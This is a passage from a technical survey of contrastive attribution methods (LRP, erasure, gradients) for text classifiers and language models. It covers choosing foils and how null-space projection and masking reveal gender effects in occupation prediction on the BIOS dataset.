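An experiment in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) suggests how much this can matter. The language model GPT-2 completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Earlier research found that some attention heads detect the repeated name and stop other heads from copying it by changing where those heads attend. Chen and colleagues attributed the logit of the repeated name minus that of the other name, here "Bob" minus "Alice". CP-LRP assigned the second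 "Bob" 26% of the positive credit, as if it mainly supported another "Bob", while AttnLRP assigned it 2%. The AttnLRP score fits the known mechanism better, although Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows the correct scores for this task.

### When subtraction is enough

For most of these methods, a word's contrastive score is its score for the predicted label minus its score for the foil. For erasure, rearranging the terms of the formula shows this. For Gradient × Input, it follows because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

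LRP needs one more step. At the last layer, coordinate $k$ of the text's vector $h$ receives relevance $h_k w_{lk}$ for the predicted label, $h_k w_{fk}$ for the foil, and $h_k (w_{lk} - w_{fk})$ for their logit difference. Below that layer, every rule multiplies the incoming relevance by fractions that depend on the text but not on the label. If we collect all these fractions in a matrix $M$ and write $s_l$ and $s_f$ for the two sets of starting values, then

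$$M(s_l - s_f) = M s_l - M s_f$$

Ferrando and colleagues use the same linearity to define the contrastive form of their method, ALTI-Logit, which tracks how much each token adds to a logit in each layer.

This result reduces computation. For a biography and a classifier with 27 occupations, 27 sets of scores are enough to explain all 351 pairs of labels. The result also means that a contrastive explanation adds no information to the two single-label explanations.

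Subtracting the foil's score from the predicted label's score gives the score for the logit difference with Gradient × Input, but not with the gradient norm. Suppose a token's gradient is (1, 0) for the predicted label and (0.9, 0.1) for the foil. Both have an L1 norm of 1, so subtracting the norms gives 0. But the gradient of the logit difference is (0.1, −0.1), which has a norm of 0.2. If the token's input vector is (2, 1), its Gradient × Input scores are 2 for the predicted label, 1.9 for the foil and 0.1 for the logit difference.

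Rescaling the scores before subtracting them also breaks the result. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, do this for Integrated Gradients and for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's output on altered texts. They divide each label's scores by their overall length (the L2 norm) and then subtract:

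$$S^C = \frac{S_l}{\lVert S_l \rVert} - \frac{S_f}{\lVert S_f \rVert}$$

If a text has two words whose scores are (4, 3) for the predicted label and (0.4, 0.3) for the foil, the words separate the labels strongly, and the plain difference is (3.6, 2.7). Rescaling turns both sets of scores into (0.8, 0.6), so the difference becomes zero for both words. Rescaling removes the information about how strongly the text supports each label, so the result no longer divides up the logit difference. Both methods could have used plain subtraction because they are linear in the output they explain. Rescaling the scores after the subtraction, for example to colour a heatmap, is harmless because it keeps their order and signs.

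Some versions of LRP are not linear at the last layer either. One rule for image classifiers counts only positive weights. Applying it to a single output unit with the weights $w_l - w_f$ keeps the coordinates where the predicted label's weight is larger than the foil's, whereas applying it to each label separately keeps the coordinates where that label's weight is positive. The two procedures can therefore give different explanations of what separates the labels.

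### Why LRP maps for different classes can look alike

The first contrastive version of LRP addressed a problem with images. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied LRP to three well-known image classifiers. For each picture, they made heatmaps for the three most probable classes and for ten others chosen at random. The heatmaps were almost identical, all highlighting the object in the foreground regardless of the class they were supposed to explain.

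Gu and colleagues attribute this to how these networks work. Many units output zero when their input is negative, and pooling layers pass on only the largest value in each small region. The picture determines which units are active, and relevance can flow back only through those units, so it takes nearly the same paths for every class. The rule they used in most layers also counts only positive weights, so it cannot show that part of a picture is evidence against a class.

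Their solution, Contrastive LRP, compares the heatmap $R$ for a class such as "zebra" with a heatmap $R_{dual}$ for a virtual class, "non-zebra":

$$R_{CLRP} = \max(0,\; R - R_{dual})$$

They propose two ways to build the virtual class. One spreads the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it back from there. The other reverses the sign of the zebra's final-layer weights. This second version depends on the rule that counts only positive weights, because with the proportional rule the reversed signs would cancel in the fraction $a_i w_{ij}/z_j$, and the heatmaps for the zebra and the virtual class would be the same.

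Contrastive LRP differs from explaining a logit difference. It has no single foil, so it cannot show why a classifier predicted "nurse" rather than "physician". It sets negative values to zero, which would hide a word like "surgery" in the biography of a dentist when the foil is "surgeon". Both heatmaps start from the same score, so under conservation their difference adds up to zero before the method removes negative values. The size of the scores therefore does not measure how far apart the logits are.

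Eberle and colleagues cite this work as the origin of contrastive LRP, but propagate the logit difference for one chosen foil and keep the signs. Ali and colleagues had earlier used LRP in the same way on a sentiment classifier, explaining the "positive" output minus the "negative" output to look for bias in how the classifier treats names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but common Western male names such as "Barry" pushed the classifier towards "positive", while "Castro" and "Chan" pushed it towards "negative".

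### The leave-one-out objection

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that LRP is a poor substitute for erasure, also called leave-one-out. Researchers often present LRP as a substitute that needs less computation.

Part of their argument is mathematical. The function $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ equals 24 when its inputs are 2, 3 and 4. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, $x_3$ receives 12 and the other two inputs receive 6 each. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, $x_1$ receives 12 instead. The explanation depends on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any one of them to zero removes the whole output.

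To test whether this matters in practice, they built two small attention networks that compute the same function in different orders and trained them on handwritten digits. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at only 0.79, and neither set correlated with leave-one-out. These networks lacked the softmax step that normally produces the attention weights. Ordinary transformers have that step, so their multiplications cannot be reordered in this way.

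In the other part, You and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an encoder similar to RoBERTa, to classify film reviews. On the short reviews of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, leave-one-out scores correlated at 0.52 with CP-LRP but only 0.22 with AttnLRP. They attribute the gap to how AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax step, particularly in the middle and later layers. On longer reviews from IMDB, both correlations were about 0.25.

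A low correlation with leave-one-out counts against LRP only if leave-one-out is a good standard. Results from You and colleagues cast some doubt on that. They also deleted words cumulatively, in order of relevance, to test how well each method separated important words from unimportant ones. Leave-one-out scored 0.78 on the short reviews, slightly below CP-LRP (0.79) and AttnLRP (0.83). On the longer reviews it scored 3.14, less than half the score of either LRP variant. This may be because leave-one-out never removes two words together, so it can miss redundant evidence. You and colleagues also acknowledge that masking words may produce texts unlike those the model was trained on.

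Nobody appears to have published a direct reply, but two other papers compare the same variants with different tests. Arras and colleagues used sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "has" rather than "have", and explained the logit difference between the two verb forms. Their score is higher the closer the subject comes to the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively from ordinary text. Higher is better in every row:

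| Test | Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with leave-one-out, short reviews (You and colleagues) | BERT | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Ranking of the verb's subject (Arras and colleagues) | BERT | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Ranking of the verb's subject (Arras and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Ranking of the verb's subject (Arras and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Cumulative removal of tokens (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | 0.049 | 0.066 |

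The better variant depends on the model and the test. For BERT and for GPT-2 small, CP-LRP does better on one test and AttnLRP on another. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ. The subject-verb test assumes that the model relies on the subject, so it partly measures plausibility.

You and colleagues compared only single-label scores. For both LRP and erasure, a word's contrastive score is its score for the predicted label minus its score for the foil, so the gap between the two methods' contrastive scores is their gap for the predicted label minus their gap for the foil. LRP's error on a word therefore cancels if it is the same for both labels and grows if it runs in opposite directions. As a result, their correlations do not show whether contrastive LRP is closer to erasure than single-label LRP is, or further from it.

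### Models that answer in words

T5 and prompted language models compute a logit for every token in their vocabulary, rather than for each label, and generate the answer one token at a time. The arithmetic is still the same, because each token has its own vector of final-layer weights, as each label does in a classifier. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh treat Gemma, a small language model from Google, the same way Eberle and colleagues treat T5, and use the label with the second-highest logit as the foil.

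A single-label explanation is less informative here because the logit for "nurse" also reflects everything that makes "nurse" a suitable next word. For example, a prompt ending with "Occupation:" raises the logits of all occupations. Yin and Neubig give the example of a model that completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Single-label explanations tend to give the highest score to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". When the foil is "crying", the contrastive explanation highlights "dog" instead.

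Because logits contain an arbitrary constant, Chen and colleagues subtract the vocabulary's average weights before explaining a single token's logit, much as Denœux does for a classifier's labels. They omit this correction for a logit difference, where any constant cancels.

Labels that consist of several tokens are harder. Suppose a model writes "psychologist" as "psych" and "ologist", and "psychiatrist" as "psych" and "iatrist". At the first token, the predicted label and the foil are identical, so their logit difference is zero and there is nothing to explain. In general, if two answers $a$ and $b$ first differ at token $k$, the log odds between them are

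$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \big[z(a_k) - z(b_k)\big] + \sum_{m>k} \log P(a_m) - \sum_{m>k} \log P(b_m)$$

where $z$ is a logit and each probability depends on the prompt and on the answer's earlier tokens. The tokens before $k$ cancel. The bracket is an ordinary logit difference, and the sums cover the rest of each answer.

There are several ways to handle labels with more than one token. Arras and colleagues discard every sentence in which either verb form has more than one token. Another option is to explain only the logit difference at the first token where the answers differ. This works well if the rest of each label is nearly certain once that token is in place, as it would be for "psychologist" and "psychiatrist". A third option is to explain the whole answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by comparing the probability of the entire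 response when that token is known with the response's probability when the token could be anything. One could make this contrastive by computing the scores for both answers on a logarithmic scale and subtracting one from the other.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, chose the second option to study mistakes in instruction following, mathematics, coding and AI agent tasks. They found the first wrong token in a model's answer and used AttnLRP to explain its logit minus the logit of a token that would have led back to a correct answer. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but a small Qwen3 model wrote one where "and" would have been correct. In the explanation, the word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against the comma for this model, but it clearly did for a larger Qwen3 model.

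Tan and colleagues found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, because they required that the alternative token lead to a correct answer and that the logit difference exceed 1. In three of the four benchmarks, they judged that the word scores alone showed what had gone wrong in most of these failures, but many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. They suggest contrasting whole phrases or reasoning steps in future. Choosing a pair is easier in a classification task, because the labels are fixed in advance and the designer can choose ones that begin with different tokens.

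### From tokens to words

All these methods score tokens, but readers and human annotators work with words. A long word such as "maxillofacial" may consist of several tokens, so their scores have to be combined into one score for the word.

For methods that divide a logit into shares, the natural way to score a word is to add up its tokens' scores. The word scores then have the same total as the token scores, and subtracting the foil's scores from the predicted label's still works. Arras and colleagues note that L1 gradient norms can be added in this way too. But adding can give a word with many tokens a high score from several small contributions. Erasure methods can instead erase the whole word at once, and the result can differ from the sum of its tokens' scores.

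Eberle and colleagues instead use max-pooling, which gives each word the highest score among its tokens. This stops long words from scoring higher just because they are long, but it favours positive evidence. A word whose tokens score 0.5 and −3 gets 0.5, even though its tokens together count against the label.

Max-pooling also breaks the subtraction result. Suppose a word has two tokens, which score 2 and 1 for the predicted label and 1.9 and −1 for the foil:

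| | First token | Second token | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Foil | 1.9 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Difference of token scores | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

With sums, the order of the steps does not matter, because 3.0 − 0.9 is also 2.1. With maxima, subtracting the word scores gives 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1, while subtracting the token scores first gives 2.0. Depending on the order, the same word can look almost irrelevant or decisive, so anyone who uses max-pooling should subtract before combining the token scores.

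Models add special tokens to the text, for example at its beginning, and these often receive very high scores although they belong to no word. Tan and colleagues leave these tokens out when scaling their heatmaps. Without them, the scores are easier to read but no longer add up to the logit difference.

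## Isolating the direction that separates two labels, and what it shows about gender in occupation prediction

Scores for single tokens are a poor measure of the effect of information spread across a text. A biography, for example, can reveal a person's gender through a first name, pronouns and many weaker cues in several sentences. Jacovi and colleagues therefore remove a word, or all the information they can find about a concept such as gender, and measure how much the classifier's choice between the predicted label and a foil shifts. They also isolate the part of the text's vector that separates the two labels.

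### The direction between two labels

The final layer computes the two logits as $w_l \cdot h$ and $w_f \cdot h$, so the logit difference is

$$y_l(x) - y_f(x) = (w_l - w_f)\cdot h = u \cdot h$$

In RoBERTa-large the vector $h$ has 1,024 coordinates, but only its component along $u = w_l - w_f$ affects the logit difference. A component at right angles to $u$ changes both logits by the same amount, so it is shared evidence. Jacovi and colleagues discard all such components by projecting $h$ onto $u$:

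$$P_u h = \frac{u \cdot h}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

The dot product of $u$ with this projected vector is again $u \cdot h$, so the projection leaves the logit difference unchanged.

In an invented classifier with two coordinates, let "nurse" be the predicted label and "physician" the foil, with $h$ = (1, 2) and $u$ = (2, 0). Projecting $h$ onto $u$ gives (1, 0), which changes the second coordinate from 2 to 0.

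| Label | Weights | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| physician | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| teacher | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |

The logit for "nurse" is still 2 higher than the logit for "physician", although both have fallen. The logit for "teacher", which was not used to choose the direction, has risen from −1 to 1 and is now higher than the logit for "physician".

### Measuring the effect of a removal

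To measure the effect of removing something, Jacovi and colleagues consider only the probability that the classifier gives to the two labels and ask what share of it goes to the predicted label. If $p$ stands for the probabilities before the removal and $q$ for those after it, their measure is

$$\delta = \frac{p_l}{p_l + p_f} - \frac{q_l}{q_l + q_f}$$

The logit difference is the log odds between the two labels, so each fraction is the logistic function $\sigma$ of that difference:

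$$\frac{p_l}{p_l + p_f} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(y_l - y_f)}} = \sigma(y_l - y_f)$$

So $\delta$ equals $\sigma$ of the logit difference before the removal minus $\sigma$ of the logit difference after it. If the difference falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the predicted label's share falls from 0.88 to 0.62, and $\delta$ is about 0.26.

Jacovi and colleagues apply the projection after the removal, but the projection does not alter the logit difference, so $\delta$ is the same with or without it. Comparing the two labels' probabilities before and after the removal gives the same number. The measure is contrastive only because it leaves out the other labels.

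The projection does matter in a test where it is the only change to the vector. There $\delta$ is always zero, so Jacovi and colleagues compare the probabilities of all the labels with a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

In the invented example, the divergence is about 0.96, nearly all of it due to "teacher". A high divergence means that the direction between the two labels is not enough to reproduce the original prediction. For biographies that the classifier labelled "attorney", the divergence was 2.195 with "paralegal" as the foil and 0.528 with "dj". The information that separates an attorney from a paralegal does little to rule out surgeons and poets, while much of the information that separates an attorney from a dj probably rules out those occupations too. The highest divergence in the published results, 4.680, was for "paralegal"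 predictions with "attorney" as the foil.

### Removing gender from the vector

Jacovi and colleagues used null-space projection to remove gender from the vectors of their BIOS classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. This method trains a linear classifier to predict gender from $h$, then deletes the component of $h$ along the direction the classifier uses. It repeats both steps on what remains until no linear classifier can predict gender from it.

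If $r$ is one such direction, with length 1, deleting it lowers the logit difference by

$$(u \cdot r)(r \cdot h)$$

The first factor measures how much the direction between the two occupations overlaps with the gender direction. The second measures how strongly this biography expresses gender. The choice between the two occupations can change only if both factors are nonzero.

Jacovi and colleagues ranked all pairs of occupations by $\delta$. These are the top five, with the share of men in each occupation in BIOS:

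| Predicted label | Foil | $\delta$ | "Male" favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| paralegal (9% men) | attorney (62%) | 0.804 | attorney |
| professor (55%) | teacher (41%) | 0.225 | professor |
| accountant (63%) | psychologist (37%) | 0.108 | accountant |
| nurse (9%) | physician (47%) | 0.084 | physician |
| teacher (41%) | poet (53%) | 0.072 | poet |

The last column comes from the sign of the cosine between $u$ and the gender direction. In all five pairs, "male" favours the occupation with the larger share of men. In most pairs, the two occupations are also close in meaning, so the rest of the biography does less to distinguish them.

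The average fall of 0.804 for paralegals is extreme. A predicted label always starts with more than half of the probability it shares with the foil, and at most all of it, so this fall leaves "paralegal" with less than 0.2 on average and "attorney" with more than 0.8.

### Masking names and pronouns

In a second experiment, Jacovi and colleagues changed the text instead of the vector. They replaced every personal name and pronoun with RoBERTa's mask token, which the model had seen throughout its original training, and computed $\delta$ for each foil. They report $\delta$ here as a percentage, so 10.5% means a $\delta$ of 0.105.

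| Predicted label | Largest positive $\delta$ | Smallest positive $\delta$ | Largest negative $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| paralegal | attorney, 10.5% | composer, 0.02% | none reported |
| interior designer | architect, 4.1% | composer, 0.08% | none reported |
| nurse | physician, 3.5% | paralegal, 0.07% | none reported |
| rapper | dj, 1.9% | paralegal, 0.13% | none reported |
| attorney | professor, 1.3% | composer, 0.02% | paralegal, −0.22% |
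| physician | professor, 0.6% | rapper, 0.005% | nurse, −0.32% |

Names and pronouns affect the choice between "paralegal" and "attorney" about 550 times as much as the choice between "paralegal" and "composer". This does not show that they contribute 550 times as much evidence, because the logistic function is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. If masking lowers the logit difference from 1.0 to 0.5, $\delta$ is 10.9%. If it lowers the difference from 8.0 to 7.5, $\delta$ is 0.02%. The same drop of 0.5 could therefore produce both of the published values for "paralegal". A small $\delta$ for a distant foil shows that names and pronouns hardly affect the outcome, but they may still change the logit difference as much as they do for a close foil.

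A negative $\delta$ means that masking raised the predicted label's share, so the names and pronouns had counted towards the foil. For physicians, $\delta$ is negative because slightly more than half of the physicians in BIOS are women, and women's names and pronouns count towards "nurse".

The negative value for attorneys is more surprising because 62% of them are men. The shape of the logistic function may explain it. Suppose that masking a man's name and pronouns lowers the logit difference between "attorney" and "paralegal" from 6 to 5, and that masking a woman's raises it from 4 to 5. The man's $\delta$ is 0.42% and the woman's is −1.13%, because her biography starts closer to the decision boundary, where the logistic function is steeper. With 62% men, the average $\delta$ is −0.17%, close to the published −0.22%, even though the average logit difference fell. An average $\delta$ can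 therefore indicate the opposite effect from the average change in the logit difference. Reporting men and women separately, or averaging the changes in logit difference instead, would avoid this problem.

### How much of the paralegal result is gender?

Removing gender from the vector gave a $\delta$ of 0.804 for "paralegal" against "attorney", while masking names and pronouns gave 0.105. One likely reason is that a masked biography still contains other signs of gender. *Bias in Bios* (2019), which introduced the dataset, deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "ms", then used the classifier's attention weights to study which remaining words acted as substitutes for gender.

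The other likely reason is that null-space projection removes more than gender. Paralegals in BIOS are mostly women and attorneys mostly men, so features that indicate a paralegal also help predict gender. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that, under certain assumptions, a linear classifier trained to predict a concept will use such correlated features even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Removing the direction that the classifier learns then harms performance on the main task.

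They tested this on RoBERTa classifiers trained only on examples with the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the label. Removing it should not have affected accuracy, but in a two-label version of a language-inference task, with negation as the concept, accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and the label were correlated in the data used for the removal. A large $\delta$ after null-space projection is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on gender.

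He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that part of the problem would remain with a better method. Take a set with equal numbers of paralegals and attorneys and the BIOS shares of men. About 71% of the women would be paralegals, but only 13% of the men. Now suppose that a removal makes the average vector the same for male and female paralegals, and the same for male and female attorneys. The remaining difference between women and men overall is

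$$\bar h_{\text{women}} - \bar h_{\text{men}} = 0.58\,(\bar h_{\text{paralegal}} - \bar h_{\text{attorney}})$$

Removing gender overall sets the left side to zero, which also makes the average paralegal and the average attorney identical and so removes the linear signal between the two occupations. Keeping that signal requires leaving some information about gender within each occupation. Experiments by He and colleagues on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays confirmed this conflict. The conflict is less severe for the BIOS classifier, because Jacovi and colleagues fitted the removal on all occupations together.

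Jacovi and colleagues don't report what happens when the same number of random directions is deleted, a simple control that would help to interpret the 0.804. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran this control for three grammatical properties in BERT. When they used null-space projection to remove one of them, the grammatical relations between words, the model's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 9%. Deleting as many random directions cut it to 5%, so the first result was not evidence that BERT needed the property. Random deletion also lowered accuracy more than the targeted removal did for one of the other two properties.

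LEACE, a more recent method, makes the smallest change to the vectors that stops any linear classifier from predicting the concept. In the same test, it deleted 41 directions, compared with 779 for null-space projection. Accuracy fell to 87%, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94%.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, used it to remove gender information from BERT vectors for BIOS. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier on the cleaned vectors brought the gap back up to 0.158. Most predictions evidently did not depend on gender, although an average over all occupations can hide a large effect on one pair of occupations.

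Both experiments indicate that gender affects the choice between paralegal and attorney, and the direction fits the data. The size of the effect is much less certain. Some of the 0.804 probably reflects lost information about the occupations themselves.

### Word overlap and negation in language inference

Jacovi and colleagues also applied the method to natural language inference, where a classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral. Classifiers are known to rely on shortcuts in this task, such as predicting "entailment" when all the main words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise.

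Removing this overlap from the vector by null-space projection gave a $\delta$ of 0.433 for "entailment" against "neutral", but only 0.006 against "contradiction". Similarly, among examples with full overlap, the classifier predicted "entailment" for 64%, "contradiction" for 29% and "neutral" for only 6%. Overlap is therefore good evidence against "neutral" and much weaker evidence against "contradiction". A single score for "entailment" would not show this difference. The doubts about null-space projection also apply to the 0.433, since overlap and the label are correlated.

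To check whether masking and $\delta$ can find a known cause, they trained a classifier on data in which every hypothesis labeled "entailment" began with "Indeed," and all others began with "Though,". The first word should matter whenever "entailment" is the predicted label or the foil, but not when the two are "contradiction" and "neutral". The method gave the expected answer in 98% of cases, and in 96% to 97% when the planted words marked one of the other two labels instead. A word that predicts the label perfectly is easy to find, so these results are little evidence that the method would find weaker cues.

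The same procedure can help explain mistakes. In one BIOS example, the classifier predicted "physician" for a text about a medical student whose patient had died, but the correct label was "surgeon". The two-word phrase with the largest effect was "top medicine" when no foil was specified and "patients died" when the foil was "surgeon". Both professions study medicine, so "top medicine" does not explain why the classifier chose "physician" over "surgeon".

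### What a linear removal can miss

Null-space projection removes only information that a linear classifier can find in the last layer's vector. If removing a concept has no effect, the last layer did not use it in that form, but an earlier layer may have. Jacovi and colleagues' first experiments using null-space projection on negation were inconclusive, perhaps because negation is no longer detectable in the last layer.

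They therefore reworded 180 hypotheses by hand, for example changing "The street is crowded" to "The street is not empty". The added negation moved the classifier towards "contradiction", an effect that had not appeared in the experiment on the vector. The effect was 0.195 against "entailment" and 0.051 against "neutral".

Researchers also often assumed that once no linear classifier could find a concept, the final layer's predictions could not depend on it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) lists Jacovi and colleagues among those who made this assumption, and proves that it holds for two labels under certain conditions but can fail for more than two.

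Their counterexample has four groups of points, one in each quarter of a plane. Two diagonally opposite groups are men and the other two are women, so no straight line can separate men from women. But a classifier with one label per quarter reveals gender through its predictions. On BIOS, classifiers they built for this purpose recovered nearly all the gender information with four to eight labels. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell two occupations apart revealed little.

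This is somewhat reassuring for an explanation with one foil, because the logit difference between two labels is linear in $h$. After a complete linear removal, men and women have the same average logit difference for every pair of labels, at least on the data used for the removal. Their averages can still differ within one occupation, such as among paralegals.

The method also handles only one foil at a time. With 27 occupations, each predicted label has 26 possible foils, each with its own direction, and a result for the foil "attorney" does not carry over to "accountant". Jacovi and colleagues suggest handling several foils at once by projecting onto a space with more than one dimension, but they did not try it.

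### Gender in later classifiers

Studies since RoBERTa-large's release in 2019 have found gender effects in other models. One of them, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), compared close and distant pairs of occupations directly, training a separate two-label classifier for each of ten pairs in BIOS. In the training data, either 99% or 80% of the people in each occupation were of the gender typical for that occupation. In the test data, everyone was of the other gender, so a classifier that relied on gender would be wrong more often than right.

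Accuracy was only 8.4% for "attorney" and "paralegal" but 74.9% for "dj" and "paralegal". The five pairs closest in meaning averaged 28.3%, and the five most distant averaged 58.4%. These results, obtained without null-space projection or $\delta$, support the main finding of Jacovi and colleagues. Distance in meaning explains only part of the difference, since the distant pair "rapper" and "psychologist" reached just 39.8%.

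The results come from an artificial setting in which the researchers trained only the final layer, on top of a fixed and fairly small encoder called DistilBERT, and made a quarter of the labels wrong. These choices make the classifier more likely to use gender as a shortcut. A training method that penalises reliance on unstable correlations raised the average for close pairs to 72.3%, but "attorney" and "paralegal" still reached only 47.1%.

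Generative language models also show gender gaps. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, gave the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B a biography and a choice between the true occupation and a related one, such as "nurse" or "physician". They compared the logits of the two answers, so the model's choice depended on the logit difference. The model was right 83% of the time. A score for the gap between men and women was 10.3 for the original model and rose to 13.2 after further training on real biographies. When they repeatedly trained the model on biographies it had generated, the score reached 20.4 in the fourth round.

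In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1 identified the occupation of 76% of the women in a BIOS sample and 69% of the men. The gaps within single occupations were typically much larger, with a root mean square of 28.5 percentage points.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes an experiment similar to masking names. The researchers put different first names into the same biographies and asked language models for the occupation, using more than 3.5 million prompts per model. The models tended to be right more often when the name's perceived gender matched the occupation's stereotype. Replacing a name keeps the text natural and compares the effects of the two genders, whereas masking tests the effect of having a name at all. Computing $\delta$ for these replacements would show which foil each name favours.

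## Choosing a foil and combining several foils

A classifier with 27 occupations allows 26 contrastive explanations of each prediction, one per foil. All 26 can be faithful even when they identify different words as important, because each answers a different question. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats the foil as part of the why-question, so changing the foil changes the question. The choice of attribution method determines how the answer to that question is computed.

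Miller also describes a contrast between two situations, where we ask why one thing happened in one case and something else happened in a similar case. For a classifier, we might ask why it labelled one biography "nurse" and a similar one "physician". The logit difference does not explain this, because it compares two labels for the same text.

### Picking one foil

The most common foil is the runner-up, the label with the second-highest logit. It shows why the classifier preferred the predicted label to the closest alternative, and choosing it doesn't require knowing the correct label or what the reader has in mind. Wang and Wang defend this choice with the example of a food-picture classifier, where people want to know why it chose apple pie over bread pudding, not over Greek salad. But the runner-up varies from text to text. If a developer averages the scores of "she" over a thousand nurses'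 biographies, the average may mix comparisons with physicians, psychologists and teachers.

When the classifier makes a mistake, the correct label is usually the more useful foil, but using it requires labelled data. The correct label may also rank far below the prediction, in which case many words contribute to the logit difference and the explanation does not point to a single fault.

If a reader expected a particular label, using it as the foil explains why the classifier didn't predict it, but somebody has to find out what the reader expected. The classifier may also lack that label. For example, BIOS has no "midwife" label, so classifiers trained on it compute no logit for "midwife".

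The remaining option is to try each label in turn, which suits an audit. Jacovi and colleagues found the strong effect of gender on "paralegal" against "attorney" by ranking all pairs of occupations. But few readers want 26 explanations of one prediction. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns software agents that act on beliefs and goals, handles an unstated foil by taking the union of all factors that explain the choice against any valid foil. With 26 foils, a union could include almost every word in a biography, so explaining a text classifier this way requires a method for combining the scores.

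### The mean, the maximum and the weighted contrast

Let $\phi_l$ be a word's score for the predicted label $l$, $\phi_s$ its score for another label $s$, and $K$ the number of labels. Wang and Wang compare three ways of contrasting $l$ with all the others:

$$\text{mean:}\quad \phi_l - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{s\neq l}\phi_s$$

$$\text{maximum:}\quad \phi_l - \phi_{f}, \quad\text{where } f \text{ is the runner-up}$$

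$$\text{weighted:}\quad \phi_l - \sum_{s\neq l}\alpha_s\,\phi_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k\neq l}e^{y_k}}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ are a softmax over the other labels only, so they add up to 1. The weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang proposed, is therefore an average of the single-foil explanations that gives more weight to more likely foils. With two labels, all three formulas give the ordinary logit difference.

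In the nurse example, the logits of 2.8 for "physician" and 1.4 for "psychologist" give weights of 0.80 and 0.20. The score of "nursing" is then 1.4 − (0.80 × −0.8 + 0.20 × −0.6) = 2.16.

| Word | Mean | Maximum | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| patients | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| hospital | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| nursing | 2.10 | 2.20 | 2.16 |
| she | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| **Total** | **3.20** | **2.50** | **2.78** |

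The mean ignores how plausible each foil is. With 27 occupations, "dj" would count as much as "physician" in the explanation of a nurse's biography. A word that favours one foil and counts against another can also score near zero. Wang and Wang found that, on pictures of 200 bird species, heatmaps using the mean were almost the same as single-class heatmaps, because the scores for the other 199 species largely cancelled. The mean contrast is $K/(K-1)$ times the result of subtracting the average over all labels, so it removes the arbitrary constant that all labels can share but does little to emphasise close rivals.

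The maximum discards every label except the top two. If a small edit to the biography made "psychologist" the runner-up, "hospital" would rise from 0 to about 1.3. In one of Wang and Wang's bird pictures, the head supported both the most probable species and the third most probable. The weighted heatmaps showed stronger support for the third, which the maximum could not reveal.

The weighted contrast doesn't show which foil a word counts against. The 0.26 for "hospital" combines a score of 0 against "physician" with 1.3 against "psychologist", and is close to neither. When one foil has nearly all the remaining probability, the weighted contrast approaches the maximum and has the same limitation.

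### Why explaining a probability is already contrastive

The weights look like one reasonable choice among many, but they follow from the softmax function. Raising the predicted label's own logit raises its probability at the rate $p_l(1-p_l)$, and raising another label's logit lowers it at the rate $p_l p_s$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to the input is

$$\nabla p_l = p_l(1-p_l)\,\nabla y_l - \sum_{s\neq l} p_l\,p_s\,\nabla y_s$$

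Taking out the common factor gives

$$\nabla p_l = p_l(1-p_l)\Big[\nabla y_l - \sum_{s\neq l}\frac{p_s}{1-p_l}\,\nabla y_s\Big]$$

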